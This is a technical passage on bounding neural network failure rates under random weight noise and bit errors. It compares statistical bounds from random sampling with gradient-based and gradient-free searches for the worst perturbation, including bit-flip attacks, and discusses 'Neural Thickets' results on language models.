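A 95% bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so if 120 models each get one, the expected number of wrong bounds is up to six. Suppose all 120 have a true failure probability of 1.2%, and each gets 300 runs. About three of them will show no failures by luck, and the rule of three will give each of those a bound of 1.0%, which is too low. A report that features only the models with no failures will include these wrong bounds.

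Roy and colleagues applied the Bonferroni correction to the bounds for their 120 models. It divides the permitted 5% chance of error by the number of models, so each bound may be wrong with a probability of 0.05/120, or about 0.04%. The chance that any of the 120 bounds is wrong then stays below 5%, even if the models share the same random draws. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the correction raises the bound on the failure rate from 0.30% to 0.78%.

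Lowering the bound back to 0.30% would take about 2,600 runs per model. The number of runs needed grows slowly, with the logarithm of the number of models. With 1,200 models instead of 120, the bound after 1,000 clean runs would be 1.0%.

#### Choosing the threshold afterwards

The Clopper–Pearson calculation also assumes that the tester fixed the accuracy threshold before seeing the results. Otherwise the tester could choose the threshold at which the sample happens to look most favorable.

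Suppose the tester can set the threshold either just below the lowest result, with no failures, or just below the second-lowest, with one. Each bound alone has a 5% chance of being wrong, but the chance that at least one is wrong is 7.6%, so a tester who picks between them after seeing the data can't claim 95% confidence. The chance that at least one bound is wrong grows as more thresholds are added to the choice.

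Roy and colleagues mention that they breached this condition in their own work. They counted how many random devices had a larger error than a device found by search, but one of their searches started from the worst random device, so the threshold depended partly on the draws. This should do no harm in their case, because no random device exceeded the threshold. By Wilks's argument, the bound already holds at the most extreme value in the sample, so it also holds at any more extreme threshold, however the tester chose it.

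This exception does not help a tester whose original requirement was stricter. If a network must stay above 85% accuracy and one of 1,000 runs scores 84.6%, lowering the threshold to 84% gives a valid bound of 0.30% on the probability of falling below 84%. That run still counts as a failure under the 85% requirement, so the bound there is 0.47%.

### The test images are a sample too

The calculations so far treat the test set as fixed. If the claim is about accuracy on new images, the choice of test images adds further error. If a network classifies 90% of 10,000 test images correctly, its measured accuracy has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.3 percentage points, from this choice.

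More runs do not reduce this error, as with the fixed subsets of examples described earlier. In the example with a spread of 2 points, 300 runs left a standard error of 0.12 points. Combining this with the image error, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares, gives a total of 0.32 points. With 3,000 runs, the total would still be 0.30 points. Reducing the image error to 0.12 points would take a test set of more than 60,000 images.

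The choice of test images also affects percentiles and failure probabilities. If the images are slightly easier than average, measured accuracy will tend to be too high in every run, and some perturbations that should count as failures will pass. More runs then make the estimated failure probability more precise, but only for those images. Roy and colleagues state that their bounds do not include this uncertainty. They measured errors on 109 to 431 held-out samples, depending on the task.

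A tester can measure a drop in accuracy more precisely than accuracy itself by using the same images before and after the perturbation. Suppose a perturbation turns 3% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, so that accuracy falls from 91% to 90%. The standard error of the drop is 0.22 points if both measurements use the same 10,000 images, compared with 0.41 points if each uses a separate set of 10,000.

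#### A guarantee covering both sources of error

The bound by Stutz and colleagues, introduced in the previous section, has an explicit formula. For n images, l patterns and a permitted error probability δ, the true average error exceeds the measured one by less than

√(ln((n + 1)/δ)/n) × (1 + √(n/l))

with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof handles the two sources separately. It first bounds how far any single image's error rate, averaged over the l patterns, is likely to stray from that image's true error rate. It then bounds how unrepresentative the n images are likely to be of all images. Both steps use Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent values between 0 and 1 is likely to stray from its expected value. The last step divides the permitted margin between the two sources so that both bounds have the same exponent.

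With a million patterns, 10,000 images and 99% confidence, 0.4 points of the 4.1-point margin come from sampling the patterns and 3.7 from sampling the images. Even with infinitely many patterns, the margin would be 3.7 points.

Part of the margin comes from the proof rather than the data. Stutz and colleagues leave out the factor of 2 that Hoeffding's inequality usually has in its exponent, and restoring it would cut the margin from 4.1 points to 2.9. For a classifier with an average error of about 7%, the normal approximation gives a margin of only 0.6 points at the same confidence, but unlike the bound, it is not guaranteed to hold.

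Stutz and colleagues also tested each of six CIFAR-10 classifiers under a million random error patterns at a 1% bit error rate, and compared the results with those from their usual 50 patterns.

| Classifier, by training method | Average error and standard deviation, 50 patterns | The same, 1 million patterns |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on the weights | 32.05% ± 6 | 31.97% ± 6.35 |
| Weights limited across the whole network | 7.18% ± 0.16 | 7.19% ± 0.20 |
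| The same, trained with random bit errors | 6.71% ± 0.11 | 6.73% ± 0.15 |
| Weights limited layer by layer | 6.53% ± 0.14 | 6.52% ± 0.14 |
| Looser layer limits, trained with 1% bit errors | 6.36% ± 0.20 | 6.29% ± 0.20 |
| Tighter layer limits, trained with 2% bit errors | 6.12% ± 0.13 | 6.12% ± 0.14 |

No average moved by more than 0.08 points, so 50 patterns were enough for these averages. The first classifier's small change was partly luck, because a standard deviation of 6 points over 50 patterns gives a standard error of 0.85 points, about ten times the change that occurred.

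The agreement and the guarantee both concern only the average error. A million runs would also have been enough to estimate a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 to within about 10%, but the published comparison reports only means and standard deviations.

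## Why does the worst of many random draws stay far from the worst possible?

Even if no run fails, a rare perturbation could still cause a severe failure. A random perturbation pushes some weights in directions that harm the network and others in directions that help it, so most of the effects cancel. The worst perturbation pushes every weight in its harmful direction at once. In a network with many weights, this does far more damage than the worst random draw, and extra runs barely narrow the gap.

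### The linear case

The gap is easiest to calculate when the network's loss changes in proportion to the perturbation. The loss is the smooth measure of error that training reduces. It suits the algebra better than accuracy, which moves in steps of one image. For a small perturbation d of D weights, the loss changes by about

g·d = g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … + g_D d_D,

where gᵢ is the sensitivity of the loss to weight i. Suppose that each dᵢ is independent of the others and uniform between −t and t.

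Each term then has a mean of zero and a variance of gᵢ²t²/3. The variances of independent terms add, so the sum has a standard deviation of t‖g‖₂/√3, where ‖g‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities. This standard deviation is the typical size of the loss change in a single run.

The worst perturbation sets dᵢ to +t where gᵢ is positive and to −t where gᵢ is negative. Each term contributes t|gᵢ|, so the loss rises by t‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute sensitivities. The rise is smaller if any weight with nonzero gᵢ moves by less than t or in the opposite direction.

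In the toy "cat" classifier from earlier, the total has sensitivities of 1 and 1.2 to its two weights. With t = 0.03, the typical change (one standard deviation) is 0.027 and the largest possible drop is 0.066, 2.4 times as large. The ratio is small because the effects of only two random changes cancel little. When D weights all matter equally, the worst change is √(3D) standard deviations, or 9.8 for 32 weights and 1,732 for a million.

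A typical random perturbation has length t√(D/3). The worst possible one has length t√D, only 1.7 times as long, and nearly all of its extra damage comes from its direction.

### How slowly the sampled worst grows

A sum of many small independent terms approximately follows a bell curve, so its chance of landing more than z standard deviations above the mean falls roughly like exp(−z²/2). The highest of N runs should be near the point where that chance is 1/N, and solving exp(−z²/2) = 1/N gives z = √(2 ln N).

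The formula gives 3.7 standard deviations for 1,000 runs and 4.8 for 100,000, so a hundred times as much computing raises the sampled worst by about 29%. Roy and colleagues point out that the formula is slightly too high at these values of N. The exact averages for a bell curve are about 3.2 and 4.4, so the rise is still only 35%.

Dividing the worst change by the sampled worst gives the gap factor:

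(‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂) × √(3/(2 ln N)), which is at most √(3D/(2 ln N)).

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives the factor's upper limit, which it reaches when all the weights matter equally. Roy and colleagues derive the same expression for the 32 settings of their optical processor but offer it only as intuition.

| Number of equally important weights, D | 1,000 runs | 100,000 runs | 1 billion runs |
|---|---|---|---|
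| 32 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 47 | 36 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | about 470 | about 360 | about 270 |

The gap between the worst random draw and the worst possible perturbation grows with the square root of the number of weights, but shrinks only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of runs. For a million weights, going from 1,000 runs to a billion reduces the gap by less than half.

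### A guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality

The bell curve is only an approximation, and it is least reliable far out in the tail. Hoeffding's inequality, used earlier to bound an average error, holds without this approximation. If independent terms have mean zero and the i-th stays within ±cᵢ, the chance that their sum reaches s is at most exp(−s²/(2Σcᵢ²)).

Here cᵢ is t|gᵢ|. To ask about a fraction a of the worst change, set s = a·t‖g‖₁. The tolerance t cancels, and the bound becomes

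exp(−a²‖g‖₁²/(2‖g‖₂²)), or exp(−a²D/2) when all the weights matter equally.

For a million weights and a = 0.1, the exponent is −0.01 × 1,000,000/2 = −5,000, and exp(−5,000) is below 10^−2,000. No conceivable number of runs would produce even a tenth of the worst change. The bound holds not only for a uniform distribution but also for a bell curve cut off at ±t, or for weights that move by exactly +t or −t on a coin toss.

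The chance that at least one of N runs reaches the fraction a is at most N times the bound for a single run. With a million weights and 100,000 runs, there is at least a 95% chance that every run stays below 0.54% of the worst change.

The inequality is much less informative for small D. With 32 settings and a = 0.5, it gives an upper limit of 1.8% on the chance per run, which would allow several such results in 1,000 runs. The bell curve gives a chance of about one in two million.

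### Where the linear argument weakens

#### Unequal sensitivities

Few networks have equally important weights, so the general form of the bound replaces D with the ratio ‖g‖₁²/‖g‖₂², which acts as an effective number of weights. If the sensitivities follow a bell curve centred on zero, the effective number is 64% of D and the gap factor falls by only a fifth.

Concentration of sensitivity in a few weights matters far more. Suppose 1,000 weights out of a million are 1,000 times as sensitive as the rest. The effective number of weights is then about 4,000, and the gap after 100,000 runs shrinks from 360 to 23. Large language models may well have this kind of concentration. *CurvZO* (2026), which describes a way to fine-tune such models without computing gradients, tracks a score related to each parameter's squared sensitivity. According to its analysis, these values are so uneven that a tiny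 subset of parameters should receive most of the sampling.

#### Correlated errors

If groups of weights share an error, fewer independent terms can cancel. Roy and colleagues tested this by giving all four layers of their processor the same eight settings, which reduced the number of independent settings from 32 to 8. That should halve the gap, according to the formula.

The gap did shrink. On two of the three tasks, the error found by search hardly changed, at 0.98 to 1.02 times its earlier value, because the damaging settings were already similar in every layer. The worst sampled error, however, rose by 14% to 48%, because random draws could no longer give different layers opposing settings. On the third task, the error found by search fell to between 0.55 and 0.86 times its earlier value. Sharing settings across layers also removes many perturbations from the tolerance set, so the experiment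 doesn't isolate the effect of having fewer settings.

#### Curvature

Curvature in the loss can narrow or widen the gap. If the loss curves upwards equally in every direction, the extra damage depends only on the perturbation's length, and the worst corner does three times as much damage as a typical run. At the other extreme, all the curvature lies along one direction to which every weight contributes equally. The damage then grows with the square of the linear sum, so the gap factor from the linear case is squared, to about 130,000 for a million weights and 100,000 runs.

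Roy and colleagues have evidence that the straight-line model can fail badly. They predicted each optical model's worst error from its sensitivity to small changes, and the predictions ranged from 0.27 to 1.79 times the error their search found. They also found that, for models trained on random perturbations from the whole tolerance set, the searched error was 2.0 to 5.4 times as far above the average as the worst of 1,000 random draws was. Under the linear formula, this ratio is at most 2.6, or about 3 with the exact expected value of the sampled worst. Chance affects each sampled worst, but the higher ratios suggest that curvature widened the gap in some of these models.

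Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, tested how well the linear approximation holds as weight perturbations grow. They added Gaussian noise to the weights of a language model with seven billion parameters and recorded each change in its most likely next token (a word or part of a word). The linear approximation reproduced 89.7% of those changes when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.001 per weight, and 25.3% when it was 0.006.

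Those tests used random directions. In the worst direction the predicted change is hundreds of times larger, so the approximation should break down at much smaller perturbations. The factor of 360 therefore describes an idealised network, and multiplying a measured loss by 360 to report a worst case would be a mistake.

#### Accuracy has a floor and can drop suddenly

Accuracy cannot fall below zero, so if random noise has already ruined a network's accuracy, the worst possible perturbation cannot lower it much further. The LeNet classifier from earlier had a 1st percentile accuracy of 19.81% under the heavier noise, so the worst possible perturbation could lower it by at most another 19.81 points.

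A network is more dangerous if its accuracy stays flat under moderate damage and then collapses. Suppose accuracy remains at 90% until the loss has risen by six standard deviations, then drops to 10%. Only about one random draw in a billion raises the loss that much, so a test of 100,000 draws has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of detecting the collapse.

Yet with a million equally important weights, six standard deviations is just 0.35% of the worst change. Moving only about 3,500 of the weights by the full tolerance in their harmful directions would produce a change that large. The tolerance set here contains a wide range of perturbations that ruin accuracy, most of them much milder than the worst corner, and random sampling misses them all. I think this is the more practical lesson of the linear case, because a network can fail under changes far smaller than the worst one.

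### Extrapolating from the tail

If more runs help so little, a tester might try to extend the tail mathematically. Extreme-value theory offers a standard way to do this:

1. Choose a high threshold, such as the error that only 1% of runs exceed.
2. Record by how much each of those runs exceeds it.
3. Fit a generalised Pareto distribution to these excesses.
4. Read off how often the fitted tail would produce a much larger error, or where it ends.

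In that distribution, the chance that an excess is larger than y is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ). The scale β controls how quickly the tail thins out at first, and the shape ξ controls how it behaves further out. The tail is heavy and has no end if ξ is positive, but if ξ is negative it stops at β/|ξ| above the threshold, which looks like an estimate of the worst case.

Roy and colleagues tried this on the four models they had tested with 100,000 random draws each. They fitted a tail to each model's 1,000 largest errors and compared it with the errors their search had already found inside the tolerance set. Two of the tails ended below the largest error the search had found. For a model that predicts fluid vorticity, the tail ended at an error of 21.6%, but the search had reached 26.2%. For a model that predicts the pressure in a fluid-filled cavity with a moving lid, the tail ended at 2.06%, but the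 search had reached 2.54%.

This was not obvious from the fits. Across the four models, the largest error they predicted for 100,000 draws was 0.94 to 1.01 times the largest observed. Resampling the data and refitting did show some instability. Depending on the model, 17.5% to 92% of the refitted tails ended below the error found by search. The tails that extended far enough implied that matching the search would take at least 20 billion draws on average.

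A fitted tail can match the data and still end in the wrong place. A bell curve has no upper limit, but a generalised Pareto tail that matches its rate of decline at the 99th percentile has a shape parameter of −0.13 and ends 5.3 standard deviations above the mean. In the linear case with 32 equal weights, the loss changes look much like a bell curve at that percentile, but their true limit is 9.8 standard deviations above the mean. The runs above the threshold contain almost no information about this limit because none of them comes near it.

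A larger sample would allow a higher threshold and a better fit, but the extrapolation would still describe the errors that the perturbation distribution tends to produce. As Roy and colleagues note, it does not bound the worst error that a perturbation in the tolerance set can cause.

### When random noise improves a model

The same reasoning should apply to the other tail, where perturbations raise a score. A widely discussed result seems to contradict this. In March 2026, Gan and Isola reported in *Neural Thickets* that adding random noise to a large language model's weights often improves its performance on a given task. They concluded that random guessing can compete with standard methods of further training.

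They define solution density as the probability that a random perturbation raises the model's score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m].

Here θ is the list of trained weights, s is the score on the task, and ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, drawn independently for each weight. The density measurements use σ = 0.001.

The density of perturbed versions that match or beat the original model rises with model size. Gan and Isola measured this by perturbing models from the Qwen2.5 family 500 times each. The share rose from 0% for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) to 64% for the largest (32 billion) on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to hit a target.

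These percentages are for a margin of zero, so a perturbation with no effect counts as a success. The models also chose their answers partly at random in the density tests, so a harmless perturbation could score above or below the original by luck. A share of around half would therefore be unsurprising even without any real improvement. Stronger evidence is that the density also rises with model size for positive margins, including gains of five percentage points.

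In the linear case, small random perturbations should often improve the score slightly. Training on a broad mixture of text leaves the weights at a compromise between many tasks, so the score on any single task usually still has a slope, and about half of all small random perturbations raise it. The linear case does not explain the 0% for the smallest model on GSM8K, where almost every direction lowered the score. Curvature is a natural explanation for that result.

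Sampling works here because the perturbations it needs to find are common. If 1% of perturbations give a useful gain, 1,000 draws will contain about ten of them. Similarly, 1,000 runs will usually reveal a failure that occurs 1% of the time. Neither result shows how close the best draw is to the best possible weights, or how close the worst draw is to the worst possible weights.

#### How much of the gain comes from the weights

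Gan and Isola's method tries up to 5,000 perturbations, keeps the 50 that score best on about 200 examples, and takes a majority vote among their answers. On GSM8K with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the unperturbed model scored 58.8%, the best single draw 67.9% and the vote 76.4%. Some of the gains are superficial, since for a three-billion-parameter model Gan and Isola attribute 19.0 points of improvement to answers in the right format and 12.3 points to better reasoning.

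They later corrected their code, which had restarted the random-number generator for each block of weights and so given blocks of the same shape identical noise. In a check with 600 perturbations on Countdown, the original code reached 54.0% and independent noise reached 55.6%, so the shared noise does not seem to explain the gains.

Dufour and colleagues reproduced large gains but question whether we can learn anything about nearby weights from them. They left the weights alone and added a fixed random bias to the model's output scores, then selected and voted as before. This raised one model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 63.3% to 81.3%, while perturbing all the weights with the same number of draws gave 74.7%. They attribute most of the benefit to varied answers, selection and voting, but do not rule out useful structure near the trained weights.

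Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes* later tested whether a high density of good perturbations makes them easy to find, using a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters on four separate portions of Countdown. He restricted the search to a few directions within an eight-dimensional set of perturbations and chose the winner before looking at the test results. The restricted search beat the unrestricted one on two portions and lost on the other two. Choosing the winner using the test answers gave stronger results, but that isn't possible in practice.

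#### The best draw also improves slowly

*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly how quickly the best draw improves as the number of draws grows. It compares the best of 200 random perturbations with the best of 1,000 in six combinations of task and model size. The best of 1,000 scored between 0.6 and 3.9 percentage points higher on the selection examples.

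Even that small gain came partly from luck on the selection examples. On MATH-500, the best of 1,000 draws scored 1.5 points higher than the best of 200 during selection, but 2 points lower on new problems. Likewise, if a tester picks the most damaging of many perturbations using one set of images, that perturbation will tend to do somewhat less damage on another set.

Cendra and colleagues also ran a guided search, which uses the scores so far to decide what to try next. With 200 trials, it found higher selection scores than 1,000 random draws in all six comparisons, although the advantage on new problems was often small. In one of its ten runs with a three-billion-parameter model on Countdown, it found a perturbation that scored 34.45% on new problems, while the best of 1,000 random draws averaged 18.89%. Random sampling never produced a model that good, and the guided search did not find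 the region again in later runs.

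## How does gradient-based search look for the worst perturbation?

An optimiser can push many weights in their harmful directions at once, which random draws almost never do. A single backward pass, the gradient calculation used in training, gives the sensitivity of the loss to every weight. The optimiser uses these sensitivities to choose a perturbation inside the tolerance set, then recalculates them to find a more harmful one. The lowest accuracy it finds is the searched worst, and the true worst case is at least as bad.

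### Replacing the count of correct answers

In 2022, Yan and colleagues defined the problem for compute-in-memory chips as finding the perturbation d that minimises the number of images the network classifies correctly, subject to |dᵢ| ≤ 0.03 for every weight.

The number of correct answers has no useful gradient, because its slope is zero almost everywhere and it jumps by one wherever an answer flips. In the toy "cat" classifier, lowering both weights by 0.001 reduces the total from 0.02 to 0.0178, but the answer is still "cat", so the number of correct answers stays the same.

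The usual replacement is based on the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The margin is positive when the answer is right. Each image contributes

max(margin, 0)

to the loss, and the search minimises the sum over all images. If the correct class scores 3 and the runner-up scores 1, the image contributes 2. An image that the network already gets wrong contributes nothing, so the search concentrates on the remaining correct answers.

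Anyone implementing this should check the sign, because the 2022 paper and its 2023 successor, in which Yan and colleagues extend the method, both print the chosen loss with its terms reversed. They give it as the highest other score minus the correct score, clipped at zero. That version is 0 for every correct answer and positive for every wrong one, so minimising it would repair errors instead of causing them. The 2023 paper lists the right version among its candidates, then reverses it in the equation it adopts. The reversed form suits a different attack, which steers the network towards a chosen wrong label, and may have come from there. The code presumably used the right sign, since the experiments drove accuracy close to zero.

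Even with the right sign, a lower loss does not always mean more errors. Suppose three images have margins of 10, 0.1 and 0.1. Halving the first margin lowers the loss by 5 without causing an error, whereas making the other two answers wrong lowers it by only 0.2. Minimizing the loss and maximizing the number of errors are sure to agree only if some perturbation in the tolerance set makes every answer wrong. A tester should therefore record both accuracy and loss at each step.

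### Projected gradient descent

The simplest search is projected gradient descent (PGD):

1. Start from the trained weights, or from a random point in the tolerance set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight.
3. Move every weight by a fixed step in the direction that lowers the margins.
4. Clip any change larger than 0.03 back to 0.03.
5. Repeat from step 2, and keep the perturbation with the lowest accuracy so far.

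Step 3 uses only the sign of each gradient because the cap applies to each weight separately. A weight with little influence can therefore move as far as any other without limiting how far the others can move. In the linear case, the worst perturbation also moves every weight by the full tolerance.

In the toy classifier, the margin on the cat image has sensitivities of 1 and 1.2 to the two weights. Both are positive, so a signed step of 0.01 lowers each weight, the first from 0.50 to 0.49 and the second from −0.40 to −0.41. The total becomes 0.49 − 0.492 = −0.002, and the answer flips.

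Adding a second image makes the search harder. Suppose it shows a dog and has inputs 0.5 and 1. Its total is 0.25 − 0.40 = −0.15, which correctly gives "dog" with a margin of 0.15. The combined sensitivities are now 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 1 = 0.2, so the first step still lowers both weights and causes the network to misclassify the cat image. The cat image then drops out of the loss, so the second step depends only on the dog image. It raises both weights by 0.01, which restores the original network. The search will keep alternating between 50% and 100% accuracy. It can never cause the dog image to be misclassified, because that image's margin can fall by at most 0.03 × 1.5 = 0.045. Step 5 keeps the most damaging result because a tester who reads only the last step may report 100%.

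The step size often shrinks during the search. For their optical processor, Roy and colleagues take 15 steps of 25% of each setting's tolerance, then 15 steps of 8%. The large steps can move a setting across its whole range, and the small ones refine the result.

Yan and colleagues use a version of PGD from earlier security research as a baseline. It looks for the smallest perturbation that makes an attack succeed, rather than the one that lowers accuracy most. It lowered accuracy only to about 10%, which is close to random guessing among ten classes. A network that gives every image the same label also scores 10% if the classes are equally common, so reaching a lower accuracy means mislabelling images from that class too. Their own method went below 10% on LeNet, the classifier of handwritten digits. The perturbed network labelled most images of other digits as 1, but it labelled about 60%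 of the real 1s as 2 or 3.

### A penalty instead of a hard limit

That method is Lagrange-based Worst-Case analysis (LWC). Instead of clipping, it adds the size of the perturbation to the quantity it minimises:

c × (sum of margin losses) + (largest weight change − 0.03).

The constant c sets the exchange rate between errors and size. With a large c, the search causes more errors but makes larger changes. The tester needs the largest c that keeps every change within 0.03, and finds it by binary search:

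1. Choose a value of c in the middle of the plausible range.
2. Run gradient descent on the combined quantity.
3. If the largest weight change exceeds 0.03, discard the upper half of the range. Otherwise, discard the lower half.
4. Repeat until the range is narrow enough, and report the accuracy for the largest c that respected the cap.

This works only if the largest change grows steadily with c. Yan and colleagues observed this on LeNet but did not prove it in general.

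The chosen values of c range from 10^−10 to 10^−3 across six networks. For LeNet, the papers plot values between 10^−12 and 10^−7 but list 10^−3 as the chosen value, so the published constants may not be a safe starting point. A tester can instead search from 10^−12 to 10^−3 and find c to within a factor of two by halving the range of exponents five times. Each halving requires a full run of gradient descent, which took 500 iterations on LeNet and 10 on the largest networks.

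The penalty depends only on the largest change, so its gradient pulls back only the weight that has moved furthest, while the others respond only to the margin loss. In the LeNet perturbation that LWC found, 65% of the weights had either not moved or moved by the full 0.03. Weights in the convolutional layers, which come first, and in the last layer were more likely to have moved than weights in the layers between. The damaged network's average confidence was 0.90 in its wrong answers and 0.47 in its right ones, so a monitor that flags low confidence would have missed most of the errors.

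### Signed steps without the penalty

The 2023 paper adds a faster method, F-LWC, which needs no constant c. It starts from the trained weights and takes signed gradient steps on the margin loss until the perturbation reaches the cap. With a cap of 0.03 and a step size of 0.01, this takes three steps. No weight can change by more than the cap in three steps, so clipping is unnecessary. Larger steps save time but give a rougher estimate.

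The printed algorithm, however, takes a step after every mini-batch (a small group of images) instead of after every pass through the data. With 50,000 images in batches of 128, three passes take 1,173 steps, which could move a weight by 11.7 instead of 0.03. An implementation that follows the printed loop therefore has to clip after each step. F-LWC then becomes PGD with the margin loss, started from the trained weights.

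### Choosing a few bits to flip

For bit errors, the search must choose a few bits to flip out of millions, rather than adjust every weight slightly. Each flip changes a weight by a fixed amount, which may be large.

One approach, from *Bit-Flip Attack* (Rakin, He and Fan, 2019), chooses which bits to flip one at a time. It ranks the bits in each layer by the gradient of the loss with respect to each bit, which is the weight's gradient multiplied by the bit's place value. The search flips the top-ranked bit in one layer, measures the loss with a forward pass, undoes the flip and moves to the next layer. After trying every layer, it makes the flip that raised the loss most and starts again. The forward pass is necessary because a gradient describes the effect of very small changes, and flipping a high bit is a large change. In ResNet-18, flipping 13 chosen bits out of 93 million cut accuracy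 from 69.8% to 0.1%, while flipping 100 random bits lowered it by less than one percentage point.

Stutz and colleagues choose all the flips together. Their search has a cap on the total number of flips, 320 for example, and allows at most one per weight:

1. Flip a random number of randomly chosen bits, up to the cap.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on 100 images with those flips in place.
3. Add a multiple of the gradient to a high-precision copy of the weights.
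4. Round the copy to 8-bit numbers.
5. Project the result back into the tolerance set, which gives a new set of flips.
6. Repeat from step 2 for 100 iterations, and return the flips that gave the highest loss.

The high-precision copy lets small updates build up over several iterations until they are large enough to change a bit.

The projection first keeps the changes to the weights that moved most, up to the cap, and resets the other weights. In each weight that is still changed, it then keeps only the highest flipped bit. Suppose the cap is two flips and three weights have moved from 64, 20 and 5 to 70, 52 and 6. The first two moved most, so the third returns to 5. Going from 20 to 52 flips only one bit, worth 32, so that weight stays at 52. Going from 64 to 70 flips two bits, worth 4 and 2, and the projection keeps only the 4, which makes the weight 68.

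This rule sometimes overshoots. Moving from 31 to 33 changes five bits in binary, from 00011111 to 00100001. Flipping only the highest of these bits gives 00111111, or 63, so the weight increases by 32 instead of 2 and ends up farther from the target than it started.

#### Chosen flips against random ones

The same paper also tests random flips, so the two methods can be compared on classifiers of the same design. These may not be the same trained networks, because their errors without flips differ slightly between the two sets of experiments. The classifier with no weight limit has an error of 4.32% in the random tests and 4.89% in the search tests. For the classifier with weights limited to ±0.05, the errors are 5.44% and 5.34%.

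| Classifier | About 4,400 random flips, average error | About 440,000 random flips, average error | Up to 320 chosen flips, highest error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on the weights | 4.60% | 32.05% | 91.18% |
| Weights limited to ±0.05 | 5.59% | 7.18% | 60.76% |

The two random columns correspond to error rates of 0.01% and 1%. In both rows, 320 chosen flips did far more damage than random flips did on average, even when there were about 1,400 times as many random flips. The starting errors differ by about half a point, which is unlikely to explain gaps of more than 50 points.

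The random columns are averages over 50 simulated chips, while the last column is the worst result from 80 searches, so the two tests measure different things. A pattern with 440,000 flips also lies far outside a tolerance set that allows only 320.

### Searches that need no gradient

Some simulators cannot supply gradients, and physical chips rarely can. A tester can still search using only the measured error. Roy and colleagues used four such methods on their optical processor, which has 32 settings:

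- Random corners set every setting to one end of its range, chosen by coin toss. In the linear case, the typical change in loss is 1.7 times that of a uniform draw, but the effects still mostly cancel.
- Coordinate ascent starts from the best of these corners and moves one setting at a time to its opposite extreme, keeping the change if the error rises. When a full sweep brings no improvement, it restarts from a random corner.
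- Differential evolution maintains a population of candidates, 256 in this case. It creates new ones by adding a scaled difference between two candidates to a third, and a new candidate replaces an old one if it gives a higher error.
- CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy) draws 16 candidates at a time from a bell curve, then moves and reshapes the curve towards those with the highest errors. It can learn that two settings are harmful in combination.

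Corners are a natural place to look because the worst perturbation in the linear case is at a corner, but in real networks it may be elsewhere. On two of the four tasks, for two of the training methods, the most damaging device found had all eight of its alignment shifts within 5% of the centre of their range. A search of all 4.3 billion corners would miss that device.

These methods work much better for a few dozen settings than for millions of weights. In the linear case, coordinate ascent finds the worst corner of a 32-setting box in one sweep of 32 evaluations. For a million weights, the same sweep would take a million evaluations, whereas one backward pass gives the sensitivity to every weight. Standard CMA-ES would also need a covariance matrix with 10^12 entries. Testers can reduce the number of variables by perturbing groups of weights together, but the search then misses any failure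 that depends on weights within a group moving differently.

### Where searches get stuck

A failed search gives a high accuracy, the same result a robust network would give. One common cause of failure is a vanishing gradient at the starting point. Stutz and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss, which is close to zero when the network is confidently right, so its gradient at the unperturbed weights is also close to zero. They therefore start the search from random flips. They also choose the number of flips at random, because starting with the maximum number caused trouble in the first few iterations.

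Roy and colleagues had another form of this problem, because the gradient for the alignment shifts in their simulator is exactly zero when the optics are perfectly aligned. Their first PGD runs started there, and the shifts in the resulting devices stayed at zero partly because the search could not change them. They now start the shifts slightly away from zero. Many of the worst devices still have shifts near zero, but a zero gradient at the starting point can no longer be the reason.

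Rounding also removes gradients, because a rounded number stays constant between jumps. The simulator therefore ignores rounding in the backward pass, which gives the search a usable but approximate direction.

Local optima are harder to notice, but the bit-flip experiments reveal a clear case because Stutz and colleagues also searched individual layers. For the classifier with weights limited to ±0.05, a search over all layers that steered every image towards one label reached an error of 35.20%, while searches confined to the first layer reached 60.76%. The search over all layers could have chosen the same first-layer flips, so it missed a much worse perturbation.

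The choice of goal can matter even more. For the classifier without weight limits, searches that only tried to raise the loss found an error of just 8.54% with 320 flips. Searches that tried to make the network give every image the same label found an error of 91.18% with the same number of flips. A tester who used only the first goal would have concluded that the network was almost immune to this many flips.

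Step size also matters. Stutz and colleagues found that their search easily got stuck in poor solutions unless the step size was right, and they used many random restarts to compensate. Some searches also need more time. In the optical experiments, differential evolution and CMA-ES were still finding higher errors when their budgets ran out, while coordinate ascent had stalled early.

The sample of images used in the search can also affect the result. Rakin and colleagues ran their search five times on each network, using a different sample of 128 CIFAR-10 images each time. For one classifier with 4-bit weights, four of the runs needed 14 to 16 bit flips to bring accuracy below 11%, but the fifth needed 50.

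Running several unrelated methods helps expose these failures. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, F-LWC found a perturbation that lowered accuracy to 1.51%, while the lowest accuracy LWC found was 4.27%. Yan and colleagues suspect that LWC's settings were not optimal. In the optical experiments, differential evolution or PGD found the highest error in 96 of the 100 models trained on randomly varied settings, and coordinate ascent did so in 13 of the 20 models trained without that variation. Agreement between methods is only weak evidence that they found the worst perturbation, because they may all have missed the same region, and only a certified bound could rule that out.

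### Checking the result on new data

A search can also overfit by exploiting quirks of the images it uses. Searching on a fixed test set is legitimate if the claim is only about that set, because the perturbed network does have the measured accuracy there. To support a claim about new images, the error must be measured on images the search never used. Stutz and colleagues search on 100 images and measure the error on 9,000 others.

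Roy and colleagues search on 64 samples and report errors on the rest. Their choice was usually a good one, since a device from coordinate ascent, CMA-ES or the random corners was worse on the new samples than the one they selected in only 3 of 120 models. But their search adjusts only 32 settings. A search over millions of weights with 100 images has much more room to overfit.

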